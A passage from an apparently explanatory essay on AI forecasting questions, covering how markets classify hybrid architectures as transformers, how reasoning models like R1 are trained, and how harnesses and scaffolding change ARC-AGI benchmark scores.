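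4 / (4 + 7 × 6) = 9%

so Jamba is clearly not a transformer under the majority rule. Qwen3-Next is one, because both of its kinds of layer count as attention. But a judge who noticed that Gated DeltaNet works by updating a fixed-size state could call it recurrence, which the rule excludes. Ordinary attention would then have only about a quarter of the mixing parameters, and Qwen3-Next would fail.

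Qwen3-Next passes under Barnett's list whether the judge classifies Gated DeltaNet as an approximation of attention or as an added recurrent layer, since the list allows both. The list also allows Jamba's Mamba layers. Those layers already keep track of order, so Jamba has no explicit positional encoding. A literal judge might reject Jamba for that, although the omission has little to do with whether attention still matters.

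Two other Manifold markets classify models by their overall resemblance to transformers. In *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a model counts as a transformer if people can still recognise it as a modified one. It doesn't count if it differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* treats a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as new if the model also meets two performance conditions.

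| Rule | Jamba | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has over half of the mixing parameters | Not a transformer | Transformer, unless Gated DeltaNet counts as recurrence |
| Barnett's list of permitted changes | Transformer, unless it needs positional encoding | Transformer |
| Still recognisable as a modified transformer | Probably a transformer | Transformer |
| A significant fusion is new | New architecture | Probably a new architecture |

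If a model with Jamba's layout became the best in the world, two markets could correctly resolve in opposite ways, one paying people who bet that transformers would last and the other paying people who bet on a new architecture.

The majority rule is the most exact of the four, but its lists overlap. Latent Space (2024) describes QRWKV6 as a Qwen model modified with "RWKV linear attention layers". The rule counts linear attention as attention and RWKV as something else, so those layers are on both lists. The rule names Mamba explicitly, which prevents a judge from reclassifying it as a form of linear attention, as some have argued it is. That would make all of Jamba's mixing attention and change the verdict. A similar layer with a new name could still raise this problem. A commenter on a related market, Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, asked whether a transformer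 should count as "ResNet-based", since it borrows from that older image network.

Counting parameters is also a questionable way to measure mixing. For each new token, an attention layer does about 4d operations per earlier token, half to compare keys and half to add up values. A Mamba layer of the original design does roughly 200d operations to update and read its state, whatever the length of the text. After 10,000 tokens, Jamba's attention layer does 40,000d operations and the seven Mamba layers together do about 1,400d, not counting the work of preparing the inputs. Attention therefore does about 97% of the mixing arithmetic with about 9% of the parameters. Jamba would have counted as a transformer under a rule based on operations on long texts.

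A rule based on memory would be harder to dispute because it wouldn't depend on what the layers are called. The judge could check whether each mixing layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token or only a state of fixed size. Seven-eighths of Jamba's mixing layers and three-quarters of Qwen3-Next's keep only a fixed-size state. The rule would need another clause for layers that attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, since many ordinary transformers include them.

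Mixture-of-experts models are easier to classify. According to a Manifold trader who asked him, Rush would count one as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. In 2022 he was less sure about diffusion models built from transformer blocks, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Diffusion language models count as new in Manifold's market on architectural advances, but a commenter on Manifold's *Will a transformer based model be SOTA for video generation* counted OpenAI's Sora as a transformer because its diffusion process runs on one.

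### When developers do not publish the design

A judge can apply these rules only if someone has described the model's design. Raschka (2026) could review ten architectures from early 2026 in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* because their developers had released the models for download. The companies with the strongest models usually keep the designs private. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes it as a transformer-style model but gives no further details of the design. That description would rule out a pure state-space network, but probably not a hybrid.

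Barnett's question stays open until information about the architecture appears, which may never happen. Under the majority rule, if the public evidence is unclear, the judge goes by whether the developers describe the model as a transformer or market it as a post-transformer or alternative architecture. This produces an answer sooner, but it makes the answer depend on marketing. A company with a model like Jamba could honestly advertise it either way, and the rule has no default for a company that says nothing.

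If an AGI is made of several models, the same market resolves based on whichever model does most of the reasoning and planning. The market's creator decides which model that is, with advice from technical sources. To judge the outcome, outsiders would need to know how the company divides the work among the models and how it built the main one.

Frankle and Rush can settle an unclear case by talking to each other. People trading on the outcome have to guess what the two would agree on, and those guesses affect the prices.

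### Different prices for similar questions

Metaculus, where forecasters state probabilities instead of trading, has two questions similar to the bet. The first, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), is about December 2025. The second, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, by will_aldred and elifland, is about 1 January 2027.

| Question | Forecasts |
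|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2025 | 85% in October 2024; 94% shortly before closing |
| Metaculus, 1 January 2027 | 72% in October 2024; 98% in November 2026 |
| Manifold, start of 2026 | 97% in December 2025 |
| Manifold, the Frankle–Rush bet | 56% in August 2025; 64% in April 2026 |

The 94% came from 66 forecasters. It shows how they expected the judge to rule, which is not the same as the ruling.

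The two Metaculus forecasts from October 2024 imply about the same risk that transformers will lose their lead, roughly 1.2% a month. This assumes that the questions measure the same thing and that transformers would not regain a lost lead. The 85% forecast implies a 15% risk of losing the lead in the 14 months to December 2025. If transformers still lead then, the 72% forecast implies a 0.72 / 0.85, or 85%, chance of keeping the lead for the next 13 months, so the risk is again 15%.

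At that rate, the forecast in November 2026, with about six weeks left, should have been about 98%, and it was. Forecasters could therefore have gone from 72% to 98% only because two years had passed and transformers still led, so the rise is not evidence that they had become more confident in the architecture.

The Manifold prices are harder to reconcile. The bet was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026, so its price in December 2025 was perhaps 60%. At that time, traders in the other market gave a 97% chance that the best language model would still be a recognisable transformer at the start of 2026. Taken literally, the two prices imply only a 62% chance (0.60 / 0.97) that transformers would keep their lead for another year. The 38% risk that they would lose it is more than twice what the Metaculus forecasts implied.

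Much of the difference may come from the wording. The market about 2026 resolves "yes" if the contest is too close to call, and it defines "transformer" broadly, while the bet doesn't define it. A commenter on the bet's market asked about Jamba specifically. Reluctance to wait for a payout probably doesn't explain the gap, since someone who bought "yes" at 64% in April 2026 and won would have made a 56% profit in under nine months, though only in play money. It is impossible to tell from the prices alone how much of the doubt was about technology and how much was about how the judge would rule.

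Some of these prices also depend on very few people, and only ten traders had set the 63% on Barnett's question. Manifold's forecast that the first AGI will be a transformer fell from 51% to 44% within three weeks in early 2026, a large move for a question that could stay open until 2049. That market is cancelled if there is no AGI by 2049, so the 44% is conditional on AGI arriving by then and doesn't measure how likely that is.

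### What a win for transformers would say about scale

Rush's research shows why the survival of transformers would not mean that scale was enough. Before making the bet, he prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and concluded that the core structure had hardly changed and that the innovations had been in datasets, pretraining and various extensions. Code from 2017 would still have looked familiar in 2022. Someone who bet in 2017 that the architecture would last those five years would have won, even though developers had changed much of what they did with it.

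One Manifold trader sold a position against transformers for a related reason, having come to expect that researchers would mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that is right, Frankle wins because the new ideas went into training. Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* has the same problem. Its title is about scaling, but a trader who asked was told that reinforcement learning and synthetic data from other models were also allowed. A high score on that reasoning test would therefore not show whether scale or better training was responsible.

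Transformers might also keep their lead even if a better architecture is possible. Rush pointed out that the transformer's inventors chose their form of attention because it ran efficiently. He thought it would be a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the smartest. Chip makers also design for the transformer, which makes alternatives slower by comparison and harder to explore. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

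Rush could win even if transformers had not reached a limit, because a new architecture could take the lead just by doing the same things with less compute, as transformers did when they replaced LSTMs.

A forecaster can also expect transformers to last and still think AGI needs a breakthrough. Traders on Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* put 50% on breakthroughs that build on transformers and only 7% on transformers being the last technology needed. Frankle holds a similar combination of views, so he could win the bet in January and still agree with Harth about AGI. In the interview where he defended his side, he said that feed-forward networks, in which he includes transformers, would not lead to humanlike general intelligence and that this would take "something fundamentally different".

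## Reasoning models: more scale or a new technique?

The biggest recent change in language models altered their training but left the architecture alone, so a judge settling the bet between Frankle and Rush could ignore it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Seven months earlier, Harth had predicted that scaled-up language models would not be AGI, even with "the application of known techniques". If a model like o1 ever becomes AGI, whoever judges his prediction will have to decide whether the model's training method was already known when he made it.

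### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained two similar models, R1 and the simpler R1-Zero.

Training starts with an ordinary pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and they differ because it picks each word partly at random. A checking program gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the words of successful solutions more likely and those of failed solutions less likely. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, decides how hard to push by comparing each solution with the others for the same problem:

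advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 1% chance. This fits the explanation in *Teaching AI to reason* for why such training did not seem to work before 2023. Researchers can know about a technique for years before models are good enough for it to be useful.

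R1-Zero learned without human examples of good reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), it scored 71% on a difficult school mathematics contest, up from about 40% for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek added human examples when it trained R1, partly because R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

Users can then apply more compute at inference, when the finished model is answering questions, without changing its parameters. They can let it write a longer chain of thought, or have it write many chains and choose among the answers.

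### Known parts in a new combination

Researchers had published every ingredient of this recipe by the month of Harth's prediction.

| Ingredient | First published |
|---|---|
| Policy-gradient learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely | 1992; PPO, a widely used version, in 2017 |
| Sampling many solutions and using a trained checker to choose one | October 2021 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps | January 2022 |
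| Training a model on its own chains that reached the right answer | March 2022 |
| Taking a majority vote among sampled chains | March 2022 |
| GRPO | February 2024 |

The closest precursor is STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in March 2022. They had a model write chains of thought, trained it on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. GRPO only just makes the cutoff, since DeepSeek published it in the first week of February 2024. But it is mainly a variant of PPO that needs less compute, so excluding it would not be grounds for calling the whole approach new.

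A system can be new even if all its parts were known. Most people would call the 2017 transformer a breakthrough, although it combined attention, published in 2014, with residual connections, which make very deep networks trainable and were published in 2015. But if every successful combination of old parts counts as new, almost no future system could be an application of known techniques, and a claim that AGI needs something new would be nearly impossible to refute.

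OpenAI may also have used something unpublished. When it announced o1, it said it had built a new reinforcement learning algorithm and a very data-efficient training process. R1-Zero, whose learning algorithm was public before the cutoff, scored 14% on the ARC-AGI puzzles described below, close to o1-preview's 18%, so whatever OpenAI invented was probably not necessary to reach that level. However, DeepSeek had a stronger pretrained model than an engineer in February 2024 would have had, and unlike that engineer, it knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked.

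### ARC Prize's changing classification

Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, and the AI researcher François Chollet had to classify these models in public as they appeared. In June 2024 they launched ARC Prize, a contest based on a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that Chollet had published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private set of puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-4o scored 5% on a similar set.

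In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) blamed such low scores on the "classic deep learning paradigm". They argued that such models relate each new situation to ones they saw in training, and cannot recombine their knowledge while working on a task. They preferred program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces the example pairs and then runs it on the new grid.

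ARC Prize at first classed o1 with earlier models. In September 2024, its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) granted that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, but said the model was still fitting a curve to its training data. Knoop and Chollet (2024) took the same view on 28 October in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Knoop said o1 could not beat the ARC-AGI puzzles and the missing idea might be "as fundamental as deep learning itself". He expected the solution to come from an outsider rather than a commercial lab training massive models.

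Less than six weeks later, on 6 December, ARC Prize (2024) announced the year's winners and described the same o1 preview model, with the same score, as "moving beyond pure deep learning" because it used ideas from program search.

Two weeks later, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results of a preview of o3. The o3-preview costs below are based on a later price estimate. ARC Prize originally put them at about $20 and $3,400.

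| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's score "a genuine breakthrough". It argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these results, and that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough.

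The size of the jump is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not trained this model directly on the puzzles, but had also given it less compute at inference and tuned it for chat, so we can't tell from its lower scores how much the puzzle training had helped o3-preview. Both scores are still well above o1's.

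Both o3-preview runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt (total tokens divided by the number of samples). The expensive run made about 170 times as many attempts, not longer ones, and some procedure then had to choose an answer. The last 12 percentage points therefore came from repeated sampling, which counts as scaffolding in this debate.

ARC Prize's own figures also weaken the claim about GPT-4. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the contestants, had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them against the example pairs. He scored 43%, more than o1 scored at high effort. Chollet and colleagues estimated that his approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, costing several million dollars for 100 puzzles. The big o3-preview run cost $456,000 for the same number. The estimate extrapolates a long way from 2,048 programs. If it is right, though, an older model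 with a program checker could have matched o3-preview at several times the price or more, so "not enough" again depends on the budget.

### Whether a chain of thought is a program search

ARC Prize could keep its view that deep learning is not enough only by classifying o3 as something other than deep learning. It described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought, which it regarded as programs written in ordinary language, but acknowledged that it was speculating. *State of the art*, a contestant's notes on the puzzles, says OpenAI very likely trained o3 with reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. In December 2024, ARC Prize cited o1 as an example of program search, but its comparison in January 2025 listed o1 as using no search.

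Chollet had suggested since 2019 that deep learning could guide a search for programs, so the classification was not just an excuse. But he also listed two ways o3 differed from what he had meant. Its programs were text that another model had to evaluate, not code that a computer could run and check, and it needed human-labelled examples to learn to write them. R1-Zero removed the second difference within weeks, at least for subjects with checkable answers. The first remained, so o3 was at best a partial success for his original proposal.

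A stricter definition, fixed in advance, would have left less room for argument. "Deep learning alone" could have meant one transformer, trained by backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how to adjust each parameter), that predicts its output directly, one token at a time. R1 meets every part of this definition except possibly "directly". It is a single network that writes one token at a time, and nothing outside it searches or checks while it answers. If the chain of thought counts as part of the output, R1 is deep learning alone, but if the model has to give the answer immediately, R1 is not. The run with 1,024 samples doesn't meet the definition under either reading, unless the network itself chose among the answers.

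In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later ranked reasoning models even higher, comparing the invention and scaling of "chain-of-thought synthesis" with the invention and scaling of transformers. They also wrote that AGI still needs new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. If they are right about the comparison but wrong that AGI needs more new ideas, and developers reach it by scaling reasoning models, then someone who said "AGI needs a new breakthrough" would have been right in February 2024 and wrong in February 2025.

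The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize team's harder set of puzzles. The team thought further gains in accuracy on this set were mostly a matter of engineering, while gains in efficiency would need new science. In late 2025 it had verified open-source software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. The software raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

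### Three quantities of scale

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. OpenAI used about a million times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-1, and "scaling" usually meant increasing that one quantity. Developers can now also scale reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, pieced together rough figures in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). His figure for o3 is an illustration, based on OpenAI using about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1. His figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart that its developer, xAI, showed at the launch in July 2025.

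| Model | RL compute as a multiple of pretraining | RL's share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| o3 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Grok 4 with ten times the RL | 10 | 91% |

At first, a tenfold increase in RL, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raised total training compute by only about 9%. Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so another tenfold increase in RL would multiply its total by (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached Grok 4's ratio but were probably close.

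He then estimated how much each kind of compute helps. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The same gain therefore takes roughly twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of inference compute. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times as much pretraining compute, about the increase from one GPT generation to the next, helps as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Matching that gain with RL would take six orders of magnitude instead of three, or a million times as much RL compute.

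For a model like Grok 4, using a million times as much RL would multiply total training compute by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He calculated that xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one that held them, and use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that scaling RL could not deliver another step of that size.

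Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's estimate rests on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope in Ord's estimate doubled, RL would need three orders of magnitude more compute instead of six, and Grok 4's total training compute would rise about 500-fold instead of 500,000-fold. With fourfold growth in compute a year, developers could reach the 500-fold increase in about four and a half years and the 500,000-fold increase in about nine and a half.

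Ord also argued that most of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Companies, he added, have to pay for those chains every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI agreed about the longer chains but expected the cost to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

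A commenter on the forum version of *How well does RL scale?* objected that RL and inference are not interchangeable, because an older model's performance levels off however long it runs, and RL raises that level. The commenter asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by giving the pre-RL version 100 times the inference compute. Ord replied that RL does make longer chains useful, and that his main claim was that growth in compute would push AI forward less strongly than before. He also admitted that one sentence in his conclusion came across as stronger than he had intended. It suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. xAI has both versions of the model, so it could run the commenter's experiment and measure how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer thinking.

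### Reasoning models under the four readings

No reasoning model has settled Harth's prediction. If one became AGI, the implications for the prediction would depend on which of the four readings of "scaled up" we used.

| Reading | Does a reasoning model count as a scaled-up GPT-4? |
|---|---|
| Pure scaling | No, because rewarding chains of thought changes the training recipe |
| Better algorithms and data | Yes, if it answers with a single chain, as R1 does |
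| Scaffolding | Yes, even if software samples many chains and chooses an answer |
| Known techniques | Yes, if any combination of published methods is allowed; no, if the combination is itself an important new method |

The last row shows a flaw in the four readings, which were supposed to nest, with each reading allowing everything the one before it allows. Anyone who agrees with ARC Prize that reasoning models were a breakthrough has to count them as scaled-up models under the second reading, which allows better training methods whenever they were invented, but not under the fourth. The readings nest only if no improvement in training is ever important enough to be a breakthrough.

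If the test is what researchers had published, the stronger case is that reasoning models are known techniques, because R1-Zero nearly matched o1-preview with a public algorithm. Reasoning models look new if the test is what experts expected. Knoop had already seen o1 when he said it could not beat the puzzles, and within two months its successor had passed the contest's 85% target, though at far more than the permitted cost.

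Harth seems to regard reasoning models as a kind of scaled-up LLM. He raised his probability that LLMs can scale to AGI when DeepSeek's model solved two of his private problems, which would not make sense otherwise. So he could hardly claim a win if one of that model's successors became AGI through more of the same training.

Someone making the prediction today would have a different problem with "pure scaling", because RL is now part of the standard recipe. Ten times as much RL would count as scaling, although the same training would have been a change of method for GPT-4. A limit on compute would also have to cover all three quantities. The proposed test of a language model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP sets no limit on inference, and o3-preview's high-compute run multiplied the compute used per answer by about 170 with no extra training.

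## Scaffolding: what may be added around the model

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one test on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest benchmark, and 70.3% in another. The tests used the same model but different scaffolding, or harness, which is the software that controls what a model sees and what happens to its output. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave an earlier figure of 79%.

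Fable therefore beat Astra on the standard harness, but the order probably reverses when each model runs on a harness adapted to it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72% without naming the harness. In the same list, the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and one of Google's models match their adapted-harness scores, so Fable's probably comes from an adapted harness too. A bet that Anthropic would have the best model on ARC-AGI-3 would win on the standard harness but probably lose on adapted ones.

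One set of weights (another word for parameters) can get such different scores because a language model keeps nothing between requests. It receives and writes text, and anything it seems to remember is in the text that the software sends it. The software can also run code that the model writes, send the same question many times, or check an answer and return it for another attempt. Even a plain chatbot needs a program that feeds the conversation back to the model, so every score involves some scaffolding.

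### What the adapted harness changed

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. At each step the model gets a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it must discover by trial what the objects do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than that median. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%.

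When the benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize tested every model with the same prompt and allowed no custom harness. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. A test with Duke University supported this reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Without a custom harness, the best model at launch scored 0.51% on the benchmark.

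In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI checked the game logs to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

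According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing two scores, one for each of two harnesses. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on both at every level of reasoning effort.

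| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

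The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The harness also changes how much inference compute appears to help. Moving from low to maximum effort adds 45 points on the standard harness but less than one with the adapter, because the score is already close to 100%. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, mean little.

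The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, so the newer model must have contributed a lot. Going from Sol on the official harness (13.3%) to GPT-6 Astra with the adapter (99.9%) is a gain of about 87 points. If we change the harness first, it adds 25 points and the model then adds 62. In the other order, the model adds 49 and the harness 37. The split is rough because Sol's scores are from the public games and Astra's are from ARC Prize's semi-private set, but the model accounts for more than half of the gain either way.

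### More elaborate harnesses

The adapter gives a model a better memory but no strategy for the games. Other developers have built harnesses that do much more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program. The software tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises it until the predictions are right. It then plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared across three harnesses on the same public games:

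| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last score had two advantages over the others. The public games are open to anyone, so Schema's designers could study them. The designers also used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. A model working on a new problem usually can't check its score and try again.

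Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, announced a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% on the official leaderboard to 99.95% with its own harness. But adding components doesn't always help. ARC Prize reported that one of the top three entries in its mid-year contest for open-source systems did best with its extra components switched off.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

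Schema's method of writing a program and testing it resembles the one Greenblatt used on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as a picture and as text, and asked it to reason about the rule and write a Python program that applied it. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them all on the example pairs. He then showed GPT-4o how the output of the most promising programs differed from the right answer and asked it to repair them, which produced about 3,000 more. He submitted the most common answers from the programs that fitted the examples.

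This method solved 50% of a public set of puzzles. A smaller version, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, scored 43%, beating o1, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%. Chollet saw the result as support for combining deep learning with program search. Greenblatt gave the model more of the credit, because it wrote programs good enough that a few thousand attempts sufficed.

A simple calculation shows why both had a point. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program for some puzzle once in every thousand attempts. Then 2,048 independent attempts have an 87% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸) of including a correct one. For a weaker model that succeeded once in a million attempts, the chance would be only 0.2%. The search can make a rare ability fairly reliable, but the model must already have that ability.

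The result also depended on the checker. The example pairs let a computer reject almost every wrong program at no risk, but few tasks outside puzzles and programming come with such a test. The result is therefore good evidence about what GPT-4o could do with an automatic check, but little evidence about whether the same scaffolding would help it choose a research project or run a company. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 from retaining reasoning doesn't depend on a checker, so it seems more likely to carry over to other long tasks.

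### Putting a price on scaffolding

Comparing scaffolding with scale requires a common unit. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced one, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They took published improvements to finished models and estimated how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. These figures also include fine-tuning, which changes the weights but typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

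The conversion depends on how much a benchmark score rises with compute. Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, a gain of 0.85 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute added 0.79 log-odds on MMLU-Pro across all their models, but only 0.47 among the larger ones. At the first rate, the harness's gain would be equivalent to using 10^(0.85/0.79), or about 12, times as much compute. At the second, it would be equivalent to using about 64 times as much. A harness therefore looks most valuable on tests where extra compute barely helps, and the equivalent increase in compute is infinite on a test where compute doesn't help at all.

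Metaculus estimated in 2026 that forecasting scaffolds, which help a model research a question and arrive at a probability, are worth about nine months of progress in base models. A length of time is easier to understand than a multiple of compute, but this estimate applies only to forecasting and depends on how fast base models were improving in that period.

The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a similar rough calculation. In July, OpenAI's two settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra passed that score on the standard harness in early September, so the settings were worth less than two months of progress. Schema brought Sol to about 95%, also in July, and no model had reached that score on the standard harness by early December, so Schema was worth more than four months. The comparison again mixes two sets of games, but it suggests that scaffolding adds no fixed amount, even for one model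 on one benchmark.

### Rules that limit the harness

A forecaster who wants to test a model rather than what is added around it can allow only general-purpose software, forbid training for the specific task, or cap the budget. For example, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage put a budget clause in their bet about AI. ARC Prize has some version of all three rules and has had to apply them to real systems.

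When ARC Prize tests models itself, it gives them no tools by default, not even the ability to run code. But its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts harnesses from outside developers if they are "general purpose and reproducible", and ARC Prize reserves the right to decide which ones qualify.

ARC Prize can't see how companies train their models, so it has no direct way to stop them from training on its puzzles. Instead, it keeps some puzzles private and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. It also requires commercial providers on its main leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has to make a model that is good at other things too. This is a weak safeguard, since a company can please its customers and still train on the puzzles.

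The budget rule has already failed in practice. The testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems below that figure. Yet all twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000, so a judge who applied the cap literally would have to throw out the 99.9% result along with the rest. A cap can also favor scaffolding instead of limiting it. It would have limited the scaffolding for o3-preview, where heavy sampling multiplied the cost. But the adapter saved money with GPT-6 Astra, so a $20,000 cap would have excluded every run on the standard harness and allowed four of the six runs with the adapter.

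Some borderline systems show how the rules differ. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that goes further. Its model stores memories, writes reusable skills, starts helper agents and rewrites its own prompt.

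| Rule | Tools the model writes during the test | A strategy people built for these tasks | Habits the model learned by training in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only, no code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| General-purpose software | Allowed if it starts with an empty workspace | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No task-specific training | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the training tasks |
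| Capped budget for the test | Allowed if cheap enough | Allowed if cheap enough | Allowed, since training is not counted |

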